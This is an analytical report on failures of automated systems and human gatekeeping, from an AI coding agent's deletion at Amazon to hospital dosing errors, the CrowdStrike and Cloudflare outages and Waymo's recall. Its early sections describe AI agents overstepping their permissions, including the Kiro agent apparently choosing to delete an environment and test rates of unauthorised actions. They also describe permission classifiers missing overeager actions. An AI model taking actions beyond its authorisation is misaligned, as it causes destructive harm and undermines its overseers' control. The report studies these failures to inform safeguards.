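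Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It also wrote that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that AWS attaches to a person or program) could cause the same problem with any tool or with a manual change. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

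The two accounts of the cause are compatible, because the employees describe which action the agent chose and Amazon describes why that action could take effect. Both conditions probably pass the counterfactual test, since the deletion would have failed under a narrower role, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but an ordinary developer tool deletes an environment only when someone tells it to, and Kiro apparently chose the deletion itself. When Amazon, which sells Kiro, says the cause was "not AI", it is therefore making a judgement about which condition deserves the blame.

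Amazon's explanation also leaves out what happened to Kiro's request for authorisation. A broad role explains only why AWS accepted the command. The engineer may have approved the deletion, or may have switched the requests off. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which fits the second possibility better but does not establish it. Amazon's internal review of the event or Kiro's logs would presumably show which happened.

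The sharper dispute is over employees' claim that another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the earlier incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In a later post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are consistent only if the earlier incident happened but did not affect AWS's services.

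Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This rule is consistent with blaming either the user or the agent, since a second reviewer might catch an engineer's bad setting or an agent's bad plan. But it does suggest that Amazon saw more to fix than one person's mistake, and The Decoder thinks it fits poorly with blaming the user.

A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), which cites other outlets, internal documents had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that the cause was again a user error that affected more than it should have.

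### How often models exceed their permissions

Tests give some idea of how often permissions fail. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, in which agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and its scaffolding. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to planted malicious instructions (17.6%), which fits the cases above, none of which involved an attacker.

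Agents that consulted the user before finishing went too far in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often when the boundary is easier to see. *DelegationBench* (2026) also reports that models ask less often while acting than their own judgements suggest they should.

Written limits help, though unevenly. An explicit rule ended one kind of overstepping in two recent models, but a third still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs (Lim and Neo, 2026, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*). In research that *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reviews, Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but the rate of such actions was 17.1% without that statement. A user who leaves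 out a limit because it seems obvious may therefore be taking a considerable risk.

Using a second model to approve or block an agent's actions also has limits. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that a permission checker built by Anthropic missed 17% of 52 overeager actions.

Newer models can do much better on a particular test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time on difficult or impossible tasks, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it exceeded its authorisation in 13.5% to 18.9% of runs, depending on the scaffolding. The same model can therefore overstep about three times as often in one test as in another, so a model that scores zero on one test may still exceed its permissions elsewhere.

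Rates in everyday use are much lower. Anthropic found incidents of unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and in those incidents the model was trying to finish the user's task. This figure and the test results measure different things, because researchers choose test situations in which an agent has a boundary to cross, and most everyday requests don't involve one. A completion is also a single response from the model, and one job may take hundreds of them. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, ten million completions would still include 1,000 incidents.

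## When a person is the gate

After the Kiro outage, Amazon began requiring a second engineer to review changes to its live systems. Human approval is a common remedy when a system does something it shouldn't, but a person can approve an action without really checking it.

An approver needs evidence about what the action will do, ideally from a source other than the system requesting approval, along with time to read it and enough knowledge to recognise a mistake. The approver must also be able to refuse without being reprimanded or having the request sent to someone more likely to approve it. Finally, the approval prompt must be hard to answer wrongly. People can click "Approve" out of habit, but they are more likely to think if they must type the name of the database they are about to delete.

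### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In 2013, a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, built his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) around the error.

The boy was in hospital for a colonoscopy. A resident, a doctor still in training, had ordered his Septra by weight, and the pharmacist asked her to change the dose to 160 milligrams, which is one tablet. She typed 160, but the order form was set to milligrams per kilogram. The boy evidently weighed about 38.5 kg, so the software calculated

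160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 tablets

Accounts differ on why the form used that unit. Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, writes that the software kept the unit from the previous order. EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, describes a default for patients under 40 kg. That default would be the wider hazard because it would affect every patient below that weight, regardless of the previous order.

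The software warned the resident about the overdose, and she clicked the warning away. She took it for "yet another annoying one with no clinical significance", in Wachter's words, quoted by EyeWorld. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, reports that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts". They had some reason to, since even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours set off an alert, according to O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, an extract from Wachter's book.

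At UCSF, a pharmacist had to approve every doctor's order before it went to a nurse (O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*). But this pharmacist had just asked for 160 milligrams, so when the order came back with the number 160 in it and a doctor's signature, he probably saw what he expected to see. The software flagged the dose more than once, and a person let it stand each time (The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*).

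A robot then packed the tablets. Wachter pointed out that a person doing this job might have noticed something odd, but the robot filled the order.

The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. She had previously given Septra only as a liquid or through a drip. The dose seemed large to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed the dose, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016). She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

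The scan compared the tablets with the order, so it could not show that the order was wrong. The resident relied on the form, the pharmacist on the resident's signature, and the nurse on the scan, so all these checks depended on one entry. The nurse's doubt was the only evidence that did not come from the order, and she had no quick way to test it.

Better prompts can help, depending on what the user has to confirm. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for prescribing to children that makes the user type an out-of-range dose a second time instead of clicking "OK". This is a good defence against typing errors. It might not have protected the UCSF patient, because the resident meant to type 160 and would probably have typed it again. A prompt to confirm 38½ tablets would have been more likely to stop the error.

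### The drug cabinet at Vanderbilt

Many hospital wards keep medicines in a locked, computerised cabinet. Normally the nurse picks a drug from the patient's list after a pharmacist has checked the order, but an override lets the nurse take a drug without that check. The policy at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville allowed staff to skip the pharmacist's review if a delay would harm the patient, according to excerpts that ZDoggMD, a doctor's video channel, published from a federal inspection report.

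On 26 December 2017 Charlene Murphey, aged 75, felt claustrophobic while waiting for a scan, and a doctor ordered the sedative Versed. The medication cabinet's log shows the order at 2:47 p.m. and the pharmacist's approval at 2:49. At 2:59 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, instead took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

Vaught told the inspectors that she could not find Versed on Murphey's list, perhaps because the cabinet listed the drug by its generic name, midazolam. She chose the override, typed "VE" and took the first drug that appeared, while talking to a nurse she was training. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not recheck the name. The cap carried the words "Warning: Paralyzing Agent", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Vaught injected the drug and left. Murphey's heart stopped, and she died early the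 next morning.

The excerpts do not describe an emergency that would have justified the override. If nobody had brought the sedative, staff would have rescheduled the scan. The radiology nurses had refused to give the sedative because the patient would need monitoring. Murphey's nurse also declined to give it, and sent Vaught. The radiology nurses' refusal was correct, but it had no effect because the request could go to someone else. Radiology staff could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was too poor to show whether she was breathing.

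Vaught testified that overriding was "part of our practice every day", according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. She said Murphey's care alone needed at least 20 overrides in three days (Becker's Hospital Review). Vaught was defending herself, but a former colleague called by the prosecution also said nurses were facing delays at the cabinets and could use overrides to get round them. Vanderbilt has never confirmed or denied that the practice was widespread. If Vaught's figure is right, people using an override no longer took it as a sign of anything unusual.

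Prosecutors called the override reckless and based a charge of reckless homicide partly on it. In March 2022 the jury convicted Vaught of negligent homicide, a lesser offence, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. The American Nurses Association and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices did not support the charges, according to UF Health's *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), which argues that she was "NOT reckless". An investigator testified at the trial that the hospital bore heavy responsibility too.

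The cabinet does not excuse all of Vaught's errors, since she could have read the name on the vial and stayed with the patient, however slow the computers were. But the two drug names differ at the third letter, so a cabinet that required at least three letters would not have offered vecuronium to someone typing "VER". Prosecuting Vaught evidently did not remove the hazard. Since her arrest in 2019, hospital staff have made or nearly made at least seven similar mistakes after typing three letters or fewer, according to KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*.

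### Alert fatigue and automation bias

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of people who receive many warnings, most of them irrelevant, to stop responding to the ones that matter. In one hospital, monitors on 66 intensive-care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, or about 1,000 per bed per day. PSNet's figure of 187 warnings per patient per day presumably counts only audible ones.

Outpatient clinicians around Boston overrode 52% of 157,000 alerts, and researchers found that 53% of those overrides were appropriate (Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*). The clinicians therefore wrongly overrode about a quarter of all the alerts (0.52 × 0.47 ≈ 0.24). For allergy warnings at two US hospitals, the override rate rose to about 88% over ten years, according to Pharmaceutical Press. Clinicians usually overrode these warnings because they seemed irrelevant,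 for example when the patient had taken the drug safely before. But they also overrode up to 74% of the warnings that concerned serious reactions and had a strong clinical basis.

Some of what is called alert fatigue may be clinicians learning that most alerts are useless. A 2017 study of primary care clinicians found more overrides when one patient triggered several alerts, but no link with the clinicians' overall workload or with seeing the same alert repeatedly, according to PSNet's summary. Other research has found that repetition does matter. If clinicians override alerts mainly because they have learned that most are useless, removing the useless alerts will help more than lightening shifts.

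*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including what one can see. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it with 80 students on a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some with only the instruments. When the aid gave no alert for an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

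Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

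These experiments included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make. They may not overstate the problem, though, because someone who works with a more reliable system has fewer chances to learn when to doubt it. Wachter told The World that people are "so used to it being righter than we are". He still thinks patients are far safer with computers than without them (UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015)), which is why the habit of deferring to them is hard to break.

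### How people answer an AI agent's requests

Coding agents can ask for approval dozens of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turn off all the prompts. Earlier in 2026, users were approving 93% of Claude Code's requests, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. By August they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

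A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. To measure a reviewer's attention, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. In Anthropic's test, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89%, according to Hyrax, a software company's blog. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

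Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode, in which the classifier reviews actions in place of the user, the default on most of its subscription plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The gap between the classifier and the testers is too large to dismiss, but paid testers have less to lose than developers guarding their own work. The catch rates also don't show how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because a classifier could catch 100% by blocking everything.

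Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This shows that the same people will refuse an agent when they are asked about a whole piece of work and can see where it leads. These figures aren't a measure of safety, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

An agent who assists driverless cars also answers questions all day, but the public knows much less about how well this works. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey put 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Markey's office reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help a car. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how many questions an agent answers in an hour or what share of the answers are wrong.

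Waymo disclosed that it has about 70 agents on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines (Hawkins, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, 2026). Its school bus recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, so there was roughly one agent for every 44 cars, though not all of the cars would have been on the road at once. The company says its agents wait for a car to request help rather than passively watching the cars (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

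That ratio may be fine while cars send questions at different times, but a power cut or a flood can make many of them send questions at once. If all 3,067 cars each sent one question at the same time and each answer took 20 seconds, 70 agents would need almost 15 minutes to clear the queue.

Waymo was the only company with agents overseas. These agents need a local driving licence but not an American one, which Markey's staff consider a safety risk because traffic rules differ. The concern is reasonable, though the agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan.

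The companies' figures for one-way delay between car and agent varied widely.

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 to US agents, 250 to overseas agents | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
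| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but they found no research or federal standard setting a limit for remote advice. At 35 mph a car covers about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay matters much less if the car has already stopped, because an agent probably needs several seconds to read a question and look at the picture.

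The wording of the question may matter more. When the Austin car sent the agent a question about the school bus's signals, either answer took one word, but a wrong "No" removed a reason to stay stopped, while a wrong "Yes" would have caused only a short wait. The company could make a wrong "No" harder to give by requiring the agent to mark the folded stop arm on the image first.

### Why most refusals are false alarms

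Suppose an agent makes 100,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Approved | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

About 98% of this reviewer's refusals are false alarms, or 55 for every harmful request caught. The reviewer makes the right decision 95% of the time, while someone who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time and works faster. A manager who counts correct decisions, delays or complaints will therefore prefer the person who approves everything.

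This pressure may make the reviewer more lenient. Suppose the rate of needless refusals falls to 0.5%, but the reviewer now catches only half of the harmful requests. Needless refusals drop from 4,995 to about 500, which everyone notices. Harmful approvals rise from 10 to 50, but that is still only one in 2,000 requests, so months may pass before anyone notices the increase.

Compared with approving everything, the stricter reviewer prevents 90 harmful actions but makes 4,995 needless refusals. Keeping that reviewer is still sensible if one harmful action does more than about 55 times as much damage as one needless refusal. Deleting a company's live database easily meets that threshold, while listing the files in a folder does not.

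Software can also raise the share of refusals that are correct by selecting which requests the reviewer sees. Suppose a filter passes on only 2,000 of the 100,000 requests, including 95 of the 100 harmful ones. With the same error rates as before, the stricter reviewer catches about 86 harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 95 harmless ones, so almost half of the refusals are now correct. The reviewer catches about four fewer harmful requests but has 98% less to read, and might use the extra time to catch more. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* is similarly selective. He leaves his own coding to auto mode but checks each review the agent does for him of a colleague's code.

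People can also have information that the system lacks. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes how a toddler's mother caught a wrongly entered weight that the hospital's systems had passed on. An automatic reviewer that runs on a language model similar to the agent's is less independent, because both may misread the same text in the same way. If both assume that a "test" database holds only test data, a developer who knows that it holds real customers' bookings can catch the mistake.

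Another argument for human approval is that somebody should be answerable for a serious decision. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls that Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, asked whether it is fair to hold a doctor answerable who has learned to trust an AI system because it was right the last 20 times. It seems unfair if the hospital sets a pace that leaves the doctor no time to disagree.

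## Software updates as a cause and as a remedy

An engineer who approves a faulty software update can disable millions of machines within minutes. Updates are also the usual way to repair an automated system after an accident, so investigators have to consider whether an update caused the accident and whether an update meant to fix the system will work.

### From author to fleet

A careful company puts several gates between the author of an update and the *fleet*, meaning all the machines that will run it:

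1. A validator checks that the update is well formed, for example that a file has the right number of fields.
2. Engineers run the update on test machines.
3. In a *staged rollout*, the company releases the change to a small share of machines first and widens it only if they stay healthy.
4. At each stage, monitoring software watches health signals, such as crashes and error rates, for a set time.
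5. If the signals get worse, the company restores the previous version, which engineers call a *rollback*.

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses these gates for its program code. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that each team decides in advance which measurements will show that a release has failed. The release goes to employees' traffic first, then to customers on free plans, then to a growing share of other customers. A rollback can start automatically.

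Configuration files and other data often skip most of these gates. At Cloudflare, a changed setting reached 90% of servers within seconds. Speed is useful when a company needs to block a new attack, and some files change so often that staging them is awkward. Cloudflare rebuilt one file every five minutes, so a version that waited half an hour for approval would be six versions behind.

Engineers may also regard data as less dangerous than code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that the security company's rapid updates are "configuration data" and "not code". The distinction offers little protection, because data determines which parts of the code run, and a new value can make the software run a line that no test has covered. Outside certification can also miss problems caused by new data. Microsoft's certification tests cover each new version of CrowdStrike's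 Windows software with the data files current at that time, but not the files that CrowdStrike sends out later.

### The twenty-first input

On 19 July 2024 a data file in a CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's *sensor* is a program that runs on each computer and looks for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine.

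The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike gave the sensor a new way to detect attacks. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, and several checks failed to catch the mismatch. Each detection rule sets a condition for each input. The sensor did not need the missing input as long as every rule's 21st condition was a *wildcard*, which accepts anything.

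| Gate | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor from its code | No check compared the number of inputs defined with the number supplied |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st position |
| Stress test | The test rule accepted any value |
| Earlier releases to customers | These rules also had a wildcard in the 21st position |
| Validator | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs |
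| The sensor's own check | It tested only whether a memory address was zero |

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which required the sensor to check the 21st input. The sensor's list held only 20, so it read just past the end and found a number that was neither zero nor a valid address. When the sensor used that number as an address to read from, Windows crashed.

The tests and the earlier releases all used a wildcard in the same position, so they amounted to repeats of one test and provided less evidence that the feature worked than they seemed to.

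CrowdStrike's summary attributes the crash to the mismatch, the missing check on the length of the list and the lack of a test without a wildcard. Those faults explain why a computer crashed, but millions crashed because CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for this kind of file. The company lists this as a separate finding, in one sentence, and does not explain why it had none. With a staged rollout, the computers in the first stage would still have crashed, but nearly all the others would probably have been spared.

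CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed kept crashing at startup before they could download a replacement, so people had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

Some of CrowdStrike's repairs are narrow. For example, its validator now accepts only a wildcard in the 21st position, which prevents this particular crash. The company also added a check on the length of the list, tests that put a real condition in every field, and a staged rollout for these files, which customers can now choose when and where to receive. The staged rollout is the most valuable of these changes because it can limit the harm from faults nobody has thought of.

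### Two proxies and one oversized file

Cloudflare had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives the company's account. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot, an automated visitor. The model based its predictions on about 60 traits of a request, called *features*. A file listed these features, and Cloudflare sent a fresh copy to its whole network every few minutes.

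At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see details of some underlying tables. The query that built the feature file selected a table by name but did not specify which database it belonged to. It therefore began to return the same columns more than once. The file grew past 200 features, the most the traffic software could accept. (Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled.)

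Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its *proxy*, the software that handles requests to their websites. The old and new versions responded differently to the file.

| | New proxy | Old proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the file | It crashed | It kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero |
| Websites that blocked bots | Visitors saw an error page | Rules turned away many genuine visitors |
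| Websites that did not use bot scores | Visitors saw an error page | No effect |
| Visible sign of failure | A surge in server errors | No server errors |

The new proxy in effect failed closed, though apparently nobody had decided that it should. The old proxy is harder to classify. It turned a missing score into a very low one, which a website's rules would treat as a sign of a bot. As with the false angles on the Qantas flight, the software that received the value could not detect that it was wrong. A separate marker for "no score" would have let each customer decide whether to admit unscored traffic.

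The old proxy did less harm overall, and the disruption eased after engineers switched two other services to fall back to it at 13:05. But its failure was harder to detect, because monitoring that counted only server errors would have shown it as healthy. During the first stage of a rollout, an obvious crash is preferable because it affects few machines and stops the release. Once a change has reached the whole network, it is usually better for the software to keep working with reduced functions.

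The outage was hard to diagnose because Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down by coincidence. The gradual rollout gave little protection because a query on one updated part could produce a bad file for the entire network.

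A rollback is much less useful if people can start it only through the system that is down. Cloudflare's engineers restored an earlier file at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The company later acknowledged that its own security systems had kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings either, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had failed.

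On 5 December 2025 another configuration change went out to the whole network at once, and 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare failed for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then extended its staged rollouts to configuration, and its *Code Orange* (2026) reports that they now cover most internal configuration changes. If the software can't read a new configuration file, it keeps the old one, and if it has no old file, it lets the traffic through. The company also created emergency access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff.

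Cloudflare says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its software detected it. This is plausible, because the fault appeared quickly and caused obvious errors in the new proxy. The company also says its new coding rules, which AI reviewers enforce, would have stopped both outages before release. That is less certain, because it depends on whether the reviewers would have noticed the relevant lines.

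### What a small first stage can catch

If a fault affects a share p of machines, and the first stage contains n machines chosen at random, the chance that it appears at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a fault that affects 1 machine in 1,000 and a first stage of 3,000 machines,

P = 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

The table gives the probability for other combinations.

| Share of machines affected | First stage of 300 | First stage of 3,000 | First stage of 30,000 |
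|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If an update has a fault that crashes 1 in 1,000 machines, sending it to a fleet of 8.5 million all at once would crash about 8,500. If the company instead tries the update on 3,000 machines first and stops at the first crash, the average falls to about 425. Almost all of that average comes from the 5% of cases in which none of the 3,000 machines crashes and the update goes to the rest of the fleet. The CrowdStrike file crashed computers so consistently that a first stage of just a handful of machines would have been enough to detect the fault.

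But somebody still has to notice the fault. With these numbers, three machines in the first stage would crash on average. CrowdStrike's count of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, or 30 machines in 3,000, so three missing sensors would not stand out. The company would need a more specific signal, such as crashes inside its own software.

The formula also holds only if the first machines resemble the rest. Cloudflare starts with its employees and free customers, so it may miss a fault in a feature that only paying customers use. A larger first stage would not help unless it included some of those customers.

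Staged rollouts can also miss faults that appear only after the rollout has finished. CrowdStrike's sensor contained the mismatch for five months before a rule triggered it, so a staged rollout of the February code would not have revealed it. Other faults appear only at the scale of the whole fleet. When Cloudflare restored the feature file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded its control panel, which would not have happened with a few machines. A fault that causes no errors, like the old proxy's false scores, can pass through every stage.

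Releasing an update in stages delays protection against attackers and leaves two versions running side by side, as Knight Capital did by accident. A planned rollout needs versions that can work together and a record of which machine has which version.

### Going back a version on the A320

Some faults depend on conditions so rare that they are unlikely to occur during a first stage. The fault suspected in JetBlue flight 1230 may be an example. On 30 October 2025, the Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark, cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air, when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. These details come from a copy of the NTSB's text on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

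Airbus suspected the ELAC, a computer that pitches and rolls the aircraft by controlling its elevators and ailerons. It determined that a recent software version, L104, was vulnerable to a *single event upset*, in which a high-energy particle flips a bit in a computer. Investigators had considered the same kind of event in the Qantas accident but could not establish that one had occurred.

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how a software update could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. Computers that vote on a result can normally outvote one flipped bit. Software can also keep three copies of each critical value and use the two that agree to repair the third. Daniels, an engineer who has written flight software, suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this protection. He calls this a guess because Airbus has not published the details.

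On 28 November Airbus told airlines to return to the previous software version, L103+, and European and American regulators made the change compulsory the same day. It affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to *Single Event Upset*, a page from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC. Most could get the old software through a simple update in the cockpit, but about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware, people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2025). Airbus soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work (Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*).

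The NTSB released a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, but has not yet determined a probable cause. The board describes the ELAC's software design only as a "possible contributing factor", and a later directive from the European regulator, EASA (2026), says the same of a malfunction in the ELAC. SIDC thinks a high-energy particle was the most likely trigger. Investigators sent other components from the aircraft to their makers for testing and later brought in an adviser from Northrop Grumman LITEF, another equipment maker, which suggests they are not looking only at the ELAC.

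The regulators were right to act before they had a final answer. EASA thought that, at worst, the fault could move the elevators far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. Going back to L103+ took most airlines little time, and that version already had a service record. A new fix for L104 would have needed testing and might have introduced another fault.

Flights without further upsets will say little about whether the reversion worked. Suppose L104 caused an average of one upset over the whole time it was in service. Even if the reversion had changed nothing, the chance of no upsets over another period of the same length would be

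e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

Engineers could get better evidence by flipping bits in both L104 and L103+ in the laboratory. Only L104 should produce the false command.

### Waymo's recall and the incidents after it

Waymo's school bus problem also began with an update. In its recall report, published by NHTSA, Waymo traces the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

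Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. In October engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and wrote a fix, which Waymo rolled out in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo decided on a formal recall on 2 December, after every affected car had received the fix. It knew of no collisions and 12 citations for the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November.

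Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. But the Austin school district had written to NHTSA about five violations that occurred after 5 November, the date of a reassuring letter from Waymo (School Bus Fleet). These violations are not necessarily evidence against the update, because some of the cars may not have received it until 17 November. The Austin events of January 2026 are stronger evidence, because the whole fleet had the update by then.

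On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

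Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports the claim about citations.

A majority of incidents after the fix can be consistent with a lower weekly rate, because the period after the fix was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. Suppose, for illustration, that NHTSA counted 10 incidents in the first period and 15 in the second. Then 60% came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 1.1 to 0.4. If NHTSA stopped counting much earlier than November 2026, the same split would be far worse for Waymo. Outsiders can't calculate the real rate because NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

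Waymo's reply is stronger evidence of improvement than it may seem, but it doesn't show that the November fix was responsible. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is 1.7 a week, a rate that would have produced about 34 over the roughly 20 school weeks since March. If Waymo's count is complete and schools have kept issuing tickets as before, something has clearly improved. NHTSA's query is about the November fix, but "since March" suggests that citations continued for about four months after it, so the improvement may be due to later changes in the software or in where the cars drive.

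The counts also measure different things. Austin documented 19 violations and Atlanta schools documented six more (Claims Journal), while NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin. A count of citations leaves out incidents that did not lead to a ticket, such as the first one that Waymo identified.

The later incidents may also have had a different cause. In the Austin event of 12 January, the car moved off after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. The recall remedy was meant for cases in which the car moved off because its software had determined that it was in the way, so the remedy may have worked as designed and still not have prevented this event.

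### Evidence that a fix worked

Investigators first need to know whether the fix removed the fault they identified. Engineers can replay recordings of the original encounters through the old and new software. The old version should fail, because a test it passes doesn't reproduce the fault. The new version should pass these encounters and others that its developers didn't use when writing it, with different buses, roads, lighting and traffic.

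To establish that children are safer at bus stops, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus that has its signals on. Success in replays is not enough, and miles driven are a poor substitute for the number of encounters. NHTSA put driving with Waymo's system at about two million miles a week in October 2025, but most of those miles presumably involved no school bus.

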